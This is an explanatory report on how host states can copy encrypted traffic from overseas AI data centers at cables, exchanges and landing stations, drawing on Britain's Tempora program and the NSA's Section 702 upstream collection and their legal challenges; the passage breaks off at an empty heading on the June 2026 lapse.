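# Interception of encrypted data-center traffic by the state that controls the cables

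## How data-center traffic reaches a point where a state can copy it

Interception of data-center traffic is the copying of data as it travels between a data center and the outside world. Nearly all of this data travels over optical fiber. Data going abroad passes through street ducts, exchange buildings and a cable landing station, where an undersea cable comes ashore and joins the land networks. The state whose territory these are on, called the host state, can order the companies that run them to give it access, or it can send its own technicians. Data-center operators usually encrypt their traffic before it leaves, so much of what the host state copies is unreadable to it. Companies that develop AI now run large data centers abroad, so how much a host state could learn despite the encryption has become a practical question for them.

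The most valuable thing such a company stores is its model weights, the numbers (often trillions of them) that make up a trained AI model. Training sets those numbers by running very large amounts of data through the model and adjusting it repeatedly. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

Even a friendly host state might take an interest in this traffic. It might want to know whether a new model is close to release, how heavily its own ministries and companies depend on a foreign service, or whether the tenant is using the site as the investment agreement describes. It might also want to help a domestic AI company. These motives are guesses based on what governments generally want to know, not on any document about an AI data center. The evidence that friendly states monitor internet traffic is stronger. *Characterizing and Avoiding Routing Detours Through Surveillance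 States* (2016) lists the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, France and Germany among the countries then doing so.

### From the server to the sea

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies a file of model weights from a server in an overseas data center to the company's storage at home. Inside the building, the file crosses switches that belong to the AI company or to the cloud company whose servers it rents. It then passes through a router and along a fiber to a room where outside carriers bring in their cables. The building may belong to a separate landlord. The host state could serve an order on any of these firms, but an order to the AI company or its cloud provider would alert the target, and technicians let in by the landlord would be working in rooms that the tenant may watch with its own cameras.

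The customer controls much less outside the data center. The metro fiber under the city's streets usually belongs to a telecommunications carrier, sometimes to a power utility or the municipality, and it runs through ducts and manholes that several firms share. A state that wants to copy traffic here would order the carrier to help. In many countries that is the national carrier, which runs the main networks, must follow the government's orders and is often state-owned. Interception laws commonly forbid a carrier to tell its customers about such an order.

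The metro fiber leads to a carrier exchange, a building where many networks connect to one another. The building's owner runs the cables between the carriers' cages, and each carrier owns the routers and transmission equipment in its own cage, so the state can seek access from either. An exchange is an efficient place to copy traffic because many customers' traffic passes through a few rooms, but the state then has to separate the traffic it wants from a great deal of other traffic.

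From there a carrier's long-distance fiber takes the file to the coast. The landing station belongs to the undersea cable's owners or to a local company that lands the cable for them, often a large carrier. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) examines 75 countries, 51 of them with undersea cables, and compares the cables' owners with the networks that carry most of each country's international traffic. At least one of the five leading networks had a connection to the cables landing in each of the 51 countries except Nicaragua, Guatemala and Guyana. In Sierra Leone the cable company's parent is the government. Where one company sells internet service and holds the cable, a single order can cover the exchange, the route to the coast and the landing station.

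Submarine line terminal equipment then converts the file between the light signals of the undersea cable and the electrical signals of the land network. *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft order from the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), notes that this equipment may be in a station near the beach or in a data center further inland. The most convenient place for a state to reach the traffic is therefore not always at the coast.

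Offshore, the cable belongs to a group of carriers or, increasingly, to technology companies. Specht (2026), in *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables*, counts more than 400 cables carrying roughly 99% of intercontinental internet traffic, with Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft paying for a growing share of new capacity. If the AI company's cloud provider owns the cable, the host state has no carrier to give orders to on the undersea stretch, but it keeps its authority over the provider's local subsidiary and the building on shore. No state has territorial power over the cable on the high seas, though every owner is still subject to its home government. At the far end, the file passes through the same sequence in reverse in the developer's own country. If the cable also lands in a third country along the way, that state may be able to copy the file too.

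### Why the landing station is easier to tap than the seabed

Tapping a cable in deep water requires a ship or submarine, a way into a cable that carries high voltage, and a way to store the copied data or bring it home. *A review of modern surveillance techniques and their presence in our society* (2022) calls the job "extremely challenging and expensive" and identifies the repeaters, the amplifiers spaced along the cable, as the easiest place to try, because the fibers are separated inside them. The fibers are also separated at a landing station, on labeled panels in a dry room with power, space for recording equipment and a land connection to carry the copy away. The host state can get in with a legal order, and the station's engineers already know which fiber is which.

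Cables also cluster where they come ashore. Malcolm and Chapsos (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure*, count about 64 telecommunications cables connected to the UK and find them most vulnerable in shallow coastal water and at their landing points. They write that the security of some landing stations continues to cause concern, partly because several cables land at the same place. Their subject is damage and hostile activity, but the same clustering makes a site convenient for a state that controls access to it and wants to copy traffic. It also matters to a customer who buys capacity on two cables as insurance. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a study of internet resilience, checks 68 cable systems with 606 landing points for pairs on the same route that come ashore within 25 kilometers of each other, because cables that lie far apart in mid-ocean can still converge on one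 coastal gateway. Two such cables might well land in the same state, and perhaps in the same building.

The US government now regulates terminal equipment as a security matter in its own right. On June 25, 2026, the FCC (2026) adopted rules that require a license for anyone who owns or operates terminal equipment on a cable landing in the United States, and called this equipment "one of the most vulnerable parts of the submarine cable networks". Most owners receive the license automatically. According to a law firm's summary, Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026), the exceptions include companies that a "foreign adversary" owns or controls, if they want to take on new terminal equipment. Holders of cable licenses may also no longer add terminal equipment from manufacturers under such control. When the FCC (2026) published the final rule on July 27, it indefinitely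 delayed the effective date of the section on who must hold a license.

The FCC was concerned about foreign companies on American soil, and about sabotage as well as eavesdropping. Its rule shows how a government regards this equipment but doesn't show that anyone has tapped it. The same reasoning applies in other countries. If a foreign owner of terminal equipment in the United States can reach the traffic, so can an owner elsewhere that takes orders from its own government.

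### How a tap copies light

A tap is a device that copies the light in a fiber while the original signal travels on. The usual kind is an optical splitter, which consists of two glass fibers fused side by side over a short length so that part of the light in one crosses into the other, in a proportion the manufacturer sets during fusing. A splitter needs no power and has no network address. Its second output is a fainter copy of the whole signal, which an amplifier can strengthen and a suitable receiver can turn back into data. Long-distance fibers carry many wavelengths at once, each its own channel, so the observer also needs a filter to separate them. The two directions of a connection normally run on two fibers, so copying both takes two splitters.

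Splitting off some of the light weakens the original signal only slightly. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), as 10 × log₁₀(power in / power out). A splitter that diverts 10% of the light causes a loss of 10 × log₁₀(1/0.9), or about 0.46 dB, and one that diverts 1% causes about 0.04 dB. A dirty connector can easily cause a larger loss than either. Ordinary long-distance fiber loses around 0.2 dB per kilometer, so the 10% splitter weakens the signal about as much as 2.3 kilometers of extra cable would, and the 1% splitter about as much as 220 meters.

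Inserting a splitter means briefly cutting the fiber, which a carrier can pass off as maintenance. Bending the fiber sharply makes some light leak out, so it can be tapped without a cut. *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection and Localization in Optical Fiber* (2026) calls reliable detection of such methods "a fundamental challenge" because they disturb the signal so little. According to *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (2022), a commercially available clip-on coupler can bend the fiber, and an illegal eavesdropping device was found on the network of the US carrier Verizon in 2003, apparently placed there to get a mutual fund company's quarterly figures before publication.

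A tap on a fiber can be detected in good conditions. The standard instrument, an optical time-domain reflectometer, sends a pulse down the fiber and times the reflections, which works well for finding a break and less well for a gentle bend. *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (2023) reports a more sensitive method, based on the way light scatters off sound waves in the glass, that located both a 1% splitter and a bend that let out 1% of the light. But methods like this require sending test light through the fiber, and most customers have no access to the fiber that carries their data. Even a customer with access may miss a tap that was there before the first measurement, because the tap's small loss is already part of the baseline for later comparisons.

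### What the customer buys from the carrier

A carrier's power over the traffic depends on the service it has sold. A carrier that sells internet transit delivers the customer's packets to any address on the internet. Every packet has a header with the sender's and recipient's addresses, which the carrier's routers must read to forward it. The carrier therefore has a readable record on its own machines of who exchanges how much data with whom. It can also copy the traffic without a splitter, because routers commonly have a maintenance function that sends a duplicate of chosen packets to another port. The carrier can filter the copy by address before passing it on. It also chooses the route the packets take out of the country.

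A leased wavelength is a channel of fixed capacity between two places, say 100 gigabits a second from the data center to a city overseas. The carrier lights the fiber and assigns the customer one color of light. The customer's data goes through the carrier's transmission equipment, which can copy it, but the carrier doesn't need to read packet addresses to deliver it. A customer can hide those addresses by encrypting the entire stream before handing it over, though the carrier still knows where the channel begins and ends.

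Dark fiber comes without the carrier's transmission equipment, so the customer attaches its own. The carrier keeps the fiber, the ducts and, on long land routes, often the huts that house the amplifiers. It can still tap the fiber by bending or splicing it, or let someone else do so, but the tap needs receiving equipment that can decode the customer's particular signal. This arrangement gives the carrier the least access to the traffic, which is one reason large companies like it for inter-site links, the long-distance connections between their own data centers.

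Undersea capacity is sold in similar forms. According to the FCC's draft, cable owners sell lit wavelengths or dark fiber, under leases of one to five years or rights of use of ten to twenty. They can also divide the spectrum of a single fiber so that several customers each run their own terminal equipment on it. The FCC argues that a company that owns terminal equipment and leases it out can still view, control or stop the traffic, and contrasts this with a company that owns only the building. That distinction holds for control through the equipment, but a building owner who works with the host state could still let it copy the traffic, because a splitter needs only access to the fiber, which runs through the owner's rooms.

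Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, raised the issue of encryption keys in a January 2026 filing that the FCC quotes. Link encryption protects everything sent over one connection until it is decrypted at the far end. If the link encryption runs between the terminal equipment at each end, whoever owns that equipment may be able to access the keys or the decrypted data. A customer can avoid this by encrypting data on its own machines before it reaches anyone else's.

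Parts of the cable industry think the FCC and Anthropic exaggerate. The International Connectivity Coalition, an industry group, told the regulator that terminal equipment belonging to a third party can affect only that party's traffic on its fiber pair. *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in May the coalition also complained of technical errors in Anthropic's comments. The fiber-pair argument is a good answer to the fear that one tenant of a cable could spy on another, but it doesn't address the risk to a customer whose data runs through equipment that somebody else owns.

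### Content, metadata and pattern

In the host state's copy of the engineer's transfer, the content is the file of weights. Metadata is information about the communication, namely the sending and receiving addresses, the time, and the number of bytes. The traffic pattern is how the volume in each direction rises and falls over time, and an observer can sometimes record it without being able to read any addresses.

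A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits, and takes at least 80 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. Good encryption prevents an observer from reading the weights, and some kinds may also hide the addresses. The observer could still see that a quiet link ran at full capacity for 80 seconds. Whether that burst stands out depends on how the operator encrypts, what else shares the link, and whether the operator fills the idle time with dummy data.

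Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the size, timing, direction and volume of traffic without decrypting it. Intelligence agencies have long treated it as a distinct discipline. According to *Characterizing and Avoiding Routing Detours Through Surveillance States*, the original agreement among the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies lists collecting traffic, analyzing traffic and breaking codes as separate activities.

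These methods are all passive, meaning that the original signal arrives intact and the state keeps a copy. A state that controls the cables can also interfere actively by blocking, slowing, rerouting or altering traffic. Anthropic's filing discusses such dangers at length, including an adversary cutting off or throttling the links that AI systems depend on. The victim of active interference has a fair chance of noticing, because the service gets worse or a cryptographic check fails. Copying has neither effect and can go on for years. From here on, "interception" means copying.

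## Tempora: Britain's collection at its cable landings

Tempora, a program that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, launched in 2011, is the best-documented case of a host state copying traffic where cables come ashore. The Guardian revealed it in June 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). *The Snowden Allegations*, an annex to a 2015 review of British surveillance powers, summarizes those documents and notes that the government neither confirms nor denies the practices they describe. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) took secret evidence from GCHQ and published its own account of the agency's bulk interception. That account broadly matches the leaked documents, though asterisks replace most of the important numbers.

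### From the fiber to the buffer

The documents are vague about how GCHQ taps the cables. In *Written opinion of Prof. Dr. Ian Brown* (2014), the Oxford internet researcher gave evidence for campaigners suing Britain. Brown expected GCHQ to use optical splitters close to where the cables land and further fibers to carry the copy to its sites at Bude, on the Cornish coast, and Cheltenham, but he called any exact prediction speculative.

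The next steps are clearer, because GCHQ explained them to its staff on an internal web page, *TEMPORA* (2012). The page lists the kinds of traffic that the system's rules "promote" from the tapped links, including web browsing, email, social media, chat, internet telephone calls and VPN traffic (encrypted tunnels, which companies often use to join their sites). The rules block "high-volume, low value traffic" such as peer-to-peer downloads, which are mostly films, music and software.

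Traffic that passes the rules goes into an "internet buffer", which keeps whole sessions for about three working days and their metadata for thirty. Analysts search it through XKEYSCORE, an NSA system that works rather like a search engine for captured traffic. If an email address becomes interesting on Thursday, an analyst can still find the messages that passed on Tuesday. A system that only compares passing traffic with a list of known addresses would have thrown them away. Open Rights Group's *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance*, a campaign group's reading of the leaked papers, adds that material about known targets goes into separate databases for long-term storage.

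The committee describes two systems. One compares traffic with identifiers of known targets and discards the rest. The other covers fewer links and runs more complicated searches, typically matching three or four criteria at once, to produce an index that analysts use to choose what to open. The government later told a court that it kept traffic for a few days to run the complicated searches, so the second system looks very much like Tempora.

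A state that intercepts traffic at its cable landings can share it with another state's analysts, as Britain did with Tempora. In a September memo, the NSA (2012) called Tempora the world's largest XKEYSCORE, more than ten times the size of the next biggest, with over 1,000 machines processing more than 40 billion pieces of content a day. With the memo, the agency opened Tempora to qualified NSA users generally, after a trial in which 300 analysts had produced over 200 reports.

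### Links tapped and links processed

The most widely repeated figure for Tempora is 21.6 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It comes from the Guardian's report that by the summer of 2011 GCHQ had put probes on more than 200 internet links of 10 gigabits per second each. There are eight bits in a byte, so the calculation is:

200 × 10 gigabits per second = 2,000 gigabits per second = 250 gigabytes per second

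250 gigabytes per second × 86,400 seconds = 21.6 million gigabytes, or 21.6 petabytes

This is what the links could carry if they were full all day. Actual traffic must have been lower, and GCHQ stored even less.

Some news reports, including those by SiliconANGLE (2013) and Rappler, described the 200 links as 200 cables. That is almost certainly wrong, since only about 64 telecommunications cables connect to the UK even now. Each link is a "bearer", one of the many channels that a cable carries. GCHQ told the committee about a transatlantic cable with 47 bearers of 10 gigabits per second, so five such cables could carry 200 links.

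GCHQ could process far fewer links than it had tapped. Its 2012 page lists 46 at three processing centers (16, 7 and 23). GCHQ could also reach many more links than it had tapped. Open Rights Group puts the number at 592 in 2010, when GCHQ could send back about a tenth of that capacity for analysis.

| What is counted | Links of 10 gigabits per second | Date | Capacity per day |
|---|---|---|---|
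| Links GCHQ could reach | 592 | 2010 | 63.9 petabytes |
| Links with probes | more than 200 | summer 2011 | 21.6 petabytes |
| Links feeding the buffers | 46 | May 2012 | 5.0 petabytes |

The rows have different dates, so they don't show exact proportions at any one moment, but GCHQ was clearly limited by processing and transport rather than access. The committee reports the same limit for 2014, when GCHQ used only a fraction of the links open to it and chose them partly by sampling links for a few seconds or minutes at a time. A link outside the 46 was therefore safe only until GCHQ found it more interesting than one of the 46.

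The GCHQ page is ambiguous about how much of the traffic on the 46 links went into the buffers. It describes what the rules promote and block, then says this "usually equates to" about 30% of the traffic. Brown takes the 30% to be the part removed, while Open Rights Group takes it to be the part kept. With all 46 links full, three days of content would come to about 10.4 petabytes on Brown's reading and 4.5 on Open Rights Group's.

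### What volume filtering means for a very large transfer

A rule that drops film downloads might also drop a file of model weights, because both are long, fast, one-way transfers. An encrypted file also takes up storage without giving an analyst anything to read. A one-terabyte file would take up only around 0.01 to 0.02% of the buffers' three-day contents. But an inter-site link running at 100 gigabits per second around the clock would carry 3.2 petabytes in three days, which is between a third and nearly three quarters of what the buffers held. An agency with 2012 equipment would have had a strong reason not to store that much encrypted traffic.

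Relying on this for protection would be unwise. Encrypted traffic between a company's sites often travels through a VPN, and VPN traffic was on GCHQ's list of traffic to keep, perhaps partly because the agency hoped to decrypt some of it later. GCHQ could also promote traffic by "IP subnet", a block of internet addresses, so one rule could have picked out everything to or from a particular data center if its addresses were visible on the link.

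The reason for filtering by volume also applies much less to metadata, because a record might take a hundred bytes whether the transfer was a short email or a terabyte of weights. Tempora may not have kept such records for the traffic it filtered out, since the government has said that metadata went through the same initial filter as content. But a state interested in when a data center sends large files could keep the records and discard the files, using almost no storage. This is an inference from how the system worked, and none of the published documents describes GCHQ doing it to a data center.

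### The companies' part

GCHQ depended on telecommunications companies for most of its access. According to Open Rights Group, the leaked documents show secret agreements with companies that provided at least 114 access points to 63 undersea cables or landing stations, some of them far from Britain. In August 2013 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung named seven companies: Verizon Business, British Telecommunications (BT), Vodafone Cable, Global Crossing, Level 3, Viatel and Interoute. Each had a codename, and BT's was REMEDY.

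A company could give GCHQ access to a cable without owning it. GCHQ's list of cables separates access through an owner from access through a company with long-term rights to capacity. BT held such rights on a cable between Denmark and Poland, and the list names BT as the source of access to that cable.

Cable & Wireless, which Vodafone bought in 2012, was the landing partner in Cornwall for an Indian company, Reliance Globalcom. The documents suggest that Cable & Wireless helped GCHQ get into Reliance's cables. They also appear to show that it helped shape the traffic so that GCHQ could collect more of it, and that GCHQ placed a full-time employee at the company. The company says it merely complied with lawful warrants. The landing partner's role is worrying for data-center operators because even a cloud provider with its own undersea cable may need such a partner.

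The companies were paid for their costs. Brown cites the Guardian's report that GCHQ told staff to disguise the source of the material because it feared that exposing the companies' role would cause "high-level political fallout". The arrangement was less voluntary than words like "agreement" and "partner" suggest, because ministers could compel carriers to cooperate. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allowed ministers to require a carrier to make its network capable of interception. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 also allowed them to give carriers general directions in the interests of national security and keep those directions secret. Brown noted in 2014 that the two commissioners who oversaw interception and the intelligence services had told Parliament that they did not supervise the use of section 94.

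### The law then and now

When the Guardian published its story, the legal basis for Tempora was section 8(4) of the 2000 Act. An ordinary interception warrant had to name one person or one set of premises. A section 8(4) warrant let GCHQ collect "external" communications, those with at least one end outside the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man), from everything a named carrier transported. The Intelligence and Security Committee counted 18 such warrants in December 2014, plus one covering GCHQ's own interception operations. Each lasted six months and could be renewed by a minister. A certificate issued with the warrant listed the kinds of material analysts could examine, in categories as broad as fraud, drug trafficking and terrorism.

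The UK Parliament replaced this system with the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which has allowed bulk interception warrants since May 2018. A warrant's main purpose must be to intercept "overseas-related communications" or to collect "secondary data" (roughly, metadata) from them. A minister must consider the warrant necessary for national security and proportionate, and a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must also approve it. The warrant must list the operational purposes for which analysts may select material. It can oblige others to help, and it also covers communications it doesn't describe if GCHQ has to intercept them to get the ones it wants.

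The Act defines overseas-related communications as those that individuals outside the British Islands send or receive. The definition doesn't mention machines, so it's unclear how it applies to an automatic transfer between two servers. This may matter little in practice, because collecting other traffic along the way is also permitted. The national security requirement probably wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, since a government could easily argue that advanced AI is a national security matter.

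Parliament amended the Act in 2024 but did not change the definition of a bulk interception warrant. The amendments dealt mainly with other matters, such as large sets of personal data and the notices that ministers serve on telecommunications operators. One amendment lets ministers require an operator to give advance notice of technical changes that would reduce the government's access, which could affect a carrier planning to add stronger encryption to its network.

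### What the court in Strasbourg ruled

Campaigners and journalists challenged the older system under the European Convention on Human Rights. On May 25, 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that the system had violated the right to respect for private life. The court's summary, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), lists three defects. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, had authorized the warrants. Warrant applications had not included the categories of search terms. Analysts could also use search terms tied to an individual, such as an email address, without prior internal authorization. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

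The court held that states may intercept communications in bulk, and that they have wide discretion to decide whether they need to do so to identify threats, as long as there are safeguards at every stage from first collection to final use. Milford (2021), a barrister's note on the judgment, points out that states have less discretion over whether the safeguards are good enough, which the court now tests against eight criteria. The judges also voted 12 to 5 to accept Britain's rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign governments.

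The findings apply only to the 2000 Act, which the 2016 Act had already replaced. Independent approval by a judge meets the first objection, at least on paper. The ruling would not prevent a European host state from copying a foreign company's data-center traffic under a properly supervised warrant.

### The argument over bulk access

The government bases its case on the difference between following a known suspect and finding an unknown one. The police and the public supply leads inside Britain, but there are far fewer leads abroad, so GCHQ has to search through a lot of irrelevant traffic to learn that a threat exists. The committee and the court both accepted this argument. The French, Dutch and Norwegian governments made similar arguments when they intervened in the case.

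Four campaign groups told the committee that collecting people's communications in bulk was wrong in itself, even if no person or computer ever looked at them. Isabella Sankey of Liberty and another campaigner said they would not change their minds even if it had prevented attacks. Sankey called the risk of some preventable harm "the price you pay to live in a free society". The committee rejected that view and said most of the public would too.

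The scale of the collection is also disputed. The committee denied that GCHQ had "blanket coverage", because the agency could reach only a small percentage of the roughly 100,000 bearers that make up the internet's core and used only a fraction of those. Just Security, a law and policy publication, called this reasoning one of the most problematic parts of the report. The critics have the stronger case, because GCHQ picked the links most likely to carry something useful, which makes the percentage a poor measure of how much of the interesting traffic it saw. The committee conceded that the number of people affected was extremely large.

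Outsiders can't judge how well bulk interception works. The committee said that GCHQ's three examples concerned some of Britain's highest intelligence priorities, but the published version redacts everything except their headings. The committee did disclose, with some surprise, that GCHQ valued bulk interception mainly for information about communications, more than for their content. Encrypting the content would leave some of that value intact. The court also said that metadata can reveal a great deal about people even when the content is encrypted.

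### What is known of today's scale

All the detailed figures for Tempora are at least fourteen years old. The count of 592 reachable links dates from 2010, the 200 probes and 21.6 petabytes from 2011, and the 46 processed links, 1,000 machines and 40 billion daily items from 2012. The most recent official information is from 2014, when the number of links GCHQ could reach was rising. About 40% of those links entered or left the UK, and the rest were entirely overseas.

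Cable capacity has grown a great deal since. Early in 2015 GCHQ told the committee about planned cables with bearers of 100 gigabits per second, ten times the old capacity. Tempora's 46 links had a combined capacity of 460 gigabits per second, less than that of five newer bearers. Computing and storage have also become much cheaper, but the government hasn't published figures showing whether GCHQ has kept up.

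The 2016 Act remains in force, as revised to August 2026. The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) recommends the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual reports as a source on how the agencies use their powers. Those reports cover warrants and compliance, but not how many links GCHQ taps or how much of the traffic it keeps.

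## Upstream: American collection through compelled carriers

The United States also copies foreign communications from cables on its own territory, through an NSA program called upstream. Upstream equipment scans passing traffic for messages linked to particular foreigners, and the NSA stores only the matches, whereas GCHQ's Tempora kept several days of traffic for analysts to search. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, authorizes the program and requires American carriers to help. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection continues under a court approval from March.

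### From the court's approval to the stored message

The process starts with a certification, in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence set out the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. Officials have confirmed certifications on counterterrorism and on weapons of mass destruction. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government, reviews the rules for choosing targets and for handling Americans' information. Its approval lasts up to a year. The judges don't see or approve the individual targets, according to a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. The government therefore doesn't have to show them evidence about a particular person, which it would have to do for an ordinary wiretap.

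Next, the government sends a written order to help, called a directive, to a company that runs part of the internet's backbone (the high-capacity circuits that carry traffic over long distances). The company can challenge it before the court, and the government can ask the court to enforce it.

The NSA then supplies selectors, such as email addresses and phone numbers, that identify an account or line a target uses. A selector can't be a person's name or a keyword such as "bomb". The target must be a foreigner whom the NSA reasonably believes to be abroad. The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

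Equipment on the carrier's circuits applies two filters. The first is meant to discard traffic with both ends in the United States, partly by checking internet addresses. The second searches what remains for selectors. Only traffic that passes both filters enters government databases. As of 2011, the NSA acquired about 26.5 million "internet transactions" a year this way, or around 73,000 a day. Tempora processed roughly half a million times as many pieces of content. The two agencies counted different things, but that alone can't explain so large a gap.

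The filters limit what the NSA stores, but the equipment must examine everything on a circuit to find matches. As with GCHQ's rules, changing the settings would be enough to select all traffic to a particular data center, so the law is the main protection for other traffic on the circuit.

### Why the NSA taps cables when it can ask companies

Under Section 702, the NSA gets far more from internet companies than from cables. It collects from the companies through a second program, PRISM, in which the FBI sends a selector to an American provider on the NSA's behalf and the provider hands over everything sent to or from that account. In 2011 the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, 91% of them through PRISM.

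A provider is also a better source when the traffic is encrypted. The encryption between a user and an email service ends at the service's servers, so the provider can usually hand over readable messages, while a tap on the cable yields only ciphertext. The provider can't do this when messages are end-to-end encrypted, because it doesn't have the keys.

Upstream reaches communications that PRISM can't. The American government has no power to send a directive to a foreign email company, but that company's traffic may cross an American carrier's circuits. As of 2014, the CIA and FBI could receive raw data from PRISM, but raw upstream data stayed in NSA systems.

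If American officials wanted a foreigner's conversations with an American chatbot, they would probably order the AI company to hand them over, because tapping the cable would take more work and give them less. This is an inference from how PRISM works, and no public document shows an AI company receiving such a directive.

### What the court learned in 2011

The most detailed public figures on upstream exist because the government had given the court a misleading description of it. On May 2, 2011, officials disclosed that upstream equipment copied whole transactions, meaning sets of packets that travel together and that a device can interpret as one unit. A transaction may be a single email or a bundle of separate messages, such as the contents of an inbox sent by a webmail service to the user's screen. If a selector appeared anywhere in the bundle, the NSA got all of it, including messages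 unrelated to the target.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the program since 2008 without knowing this. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, Judge John Bates wrote that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program for the third time in less than three years.

To find out how many purely American messages the NSA was collecting, its staff examined a random sample of 50,440 transactions by hand. They drew it from the 13.25 million that upstream had acquired in the first half of the year. About 90% contained a single communication. The other 5,081 were bundles, and 10 of these held at least one message whose sender and recipients were all in the United States. Scaled up to the full six months, that gives:

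13.25 million × 10 ÷ 50,440 ≈ 2,600 bundles

Allowing for sampling error, the NSA put the number between 996 and 4,965, which the court turned into 2,000 to 10,000 a year. The reviewers hadn't checked the single communications for domestic messages. The NSA argued that the rate among them should be no higher than among the bundles, so the court used the bundles' rate as a ceiling:

90% of 13.25 million × 10 ÷ 5,081 ≈ 23,000 messages in six months, or about 46,000 a year

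These numbers are small compared with 26.5 million transactions, but the law forbade the NSA from intentionally collecting such messages, and the court had believed that collecting them was only a theoretical possibility.

Domestic messages got past the first filter because an email travels in several legs, and the header on each leg gives only the addresses of the machines at either end of that leg. A message from Chicago to Miami that passes through a foreign server therefore looks international for part of its trip. A message between two foreign countries also comes within reach of upstream collection if its route crosses an American circuit. A data-center operator therefore needs to know the route its traffic takes as well as where it starts and ends.

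Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The government had to correct the rules or stop this part of the collection. It corrected them, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the new rules in a later opinion. The NSA eventually deleted the upstream material it had collected before the change. The ruling protected Americans and people in the United States but gave foreigners abroad no new rights against having their own messages copied.

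### The end of "about" collection

Until 2017, the NSA also collected messages that merely mentioned a selector. If two people who were not targets exchanged an email with a target's address in the text, upstream equipment could copy it. The government called these "about" communications. The PCLOB found in 2014 that this collection happened partly because the equipment couldn't automatically separate messages that mentioned a target's address from some kinds of internet activity by the target. The surveillance court had accepted the practice in 2008, reasoning that the user of the selector was still the target.

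The practice ended after another compliance failure. In October 2016, the government told the court that NSA analysts had been breaking the rules introduced after the 2011 ruling by searching upstream data for Americans' communications. The court delayed its annual approval. On April 28, 2017, the NSA announced that it would collect only messages to or from a target and delete most of the upstream internet data it already had.

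In 2018 Congress allowed the NSA to restart "about" collection if the court approved and lawmakers had advance notice. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy organization, later supported a ban on restarting it without congressional approval, and Congress removed the option in 2024.

Upstream has also changed in other ways. In a second report, in September 2023, the PCLOB listed the "NSA's new approach to upstream collection" among the program's significant privacy risks, as quoted in Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023). The descriptions from 2011 and 2014 are therefore useful for understanding the basic method but may be wrong about current details.

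For traffic between data centers, the main uncertainty is what can serve as a selector. An encrypted transfer between two servers has no email address that a filter could read, but its internet addresses are often visible. The PCLOB defined a selector as a specific communications facility that a target uses. The internet address of a foreign company's server might well meet that definition.

### The 2024 definition and data centers

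A directive can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". The original definition covered telecommunications carriers, email and messaging services, companies that offer storage or computing to the public, and other communication service providers with access to communications. This clearly included cloud companies, but it was less clear whether it included a company that owns a building that houses other people's servers and offers no communication service itself.

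One company refused a directive on these grounds. The surveillance court ruled for it in 2022, and the appeals court agreed in 2023, noting that Congress could change the law. The company's type of business is redacted in the published opinions, but the New York Times reported in April 2024 that it was a data center for cloud computing.

Congress changed the definition that same month, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The new wording covers any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centers. A data-center landlord whose staff can enter the server halls or the room where carriers bring in their cables has access to such equipment, so the definition almost certainly covers data-center operators. On a literal reading, it could also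 cover repair contractors.

Opponents, led by Senator Ron Wyden, objected to that breadth. The Justice Department promised Congress that it would use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case. That may reassure repair contractors, but the promise doesn't protect data centers if the Times was right about the company.

If an AI developer rents data-center space in the United States, the government can serve a directive on the landlord without contacting the developer. The directive requires the landlord to keep the collection secret, so the developer would probably not find out. But the landlord can hand over only what it can reach, which is ciphertext if the developer encrypts its traffic.

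Congress could still narrow the definition. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would do so and add a warrant requirement, while a House bill would restore Section 702 unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

### Host state for some companies, home state for others

The United States is the host state for foreign companies that keep servers there, and for foreign traffic that crosses its networks on its way elsewhere. Suppose a European company runs its computing in Virginia and connects it to headquarters in Europe. The people at headquarters are foreigners abroad, so the US government can target them if it expects to get foreign intelligence from them. Their connection depends on American carriers, and perhaps an American landlord, that the government can compel to help.

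For an American AI company with a data center overseas, the United States is the home state, and another government controls the landing stations and carriers near the data center. When the engineer's file of weights arrives in the United States, it crosses circuits subject to Section 702, which allows the government to target the company's foreign users but not the American company itself.

A foreigner who uses an American AI service from an overseas data center may therefore be exposed to two governments. The host state can copy the traffic from the cable, and the American government can order the company to hand over the conversation. Encrypting the connection helps against the host state but does not protect against an order to the company.

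Section 702 also governs collection only when the government compels these companies to help. The NSA has collected data abroad under looser rules, most famously from the links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centers.

### The lapse of June 2026

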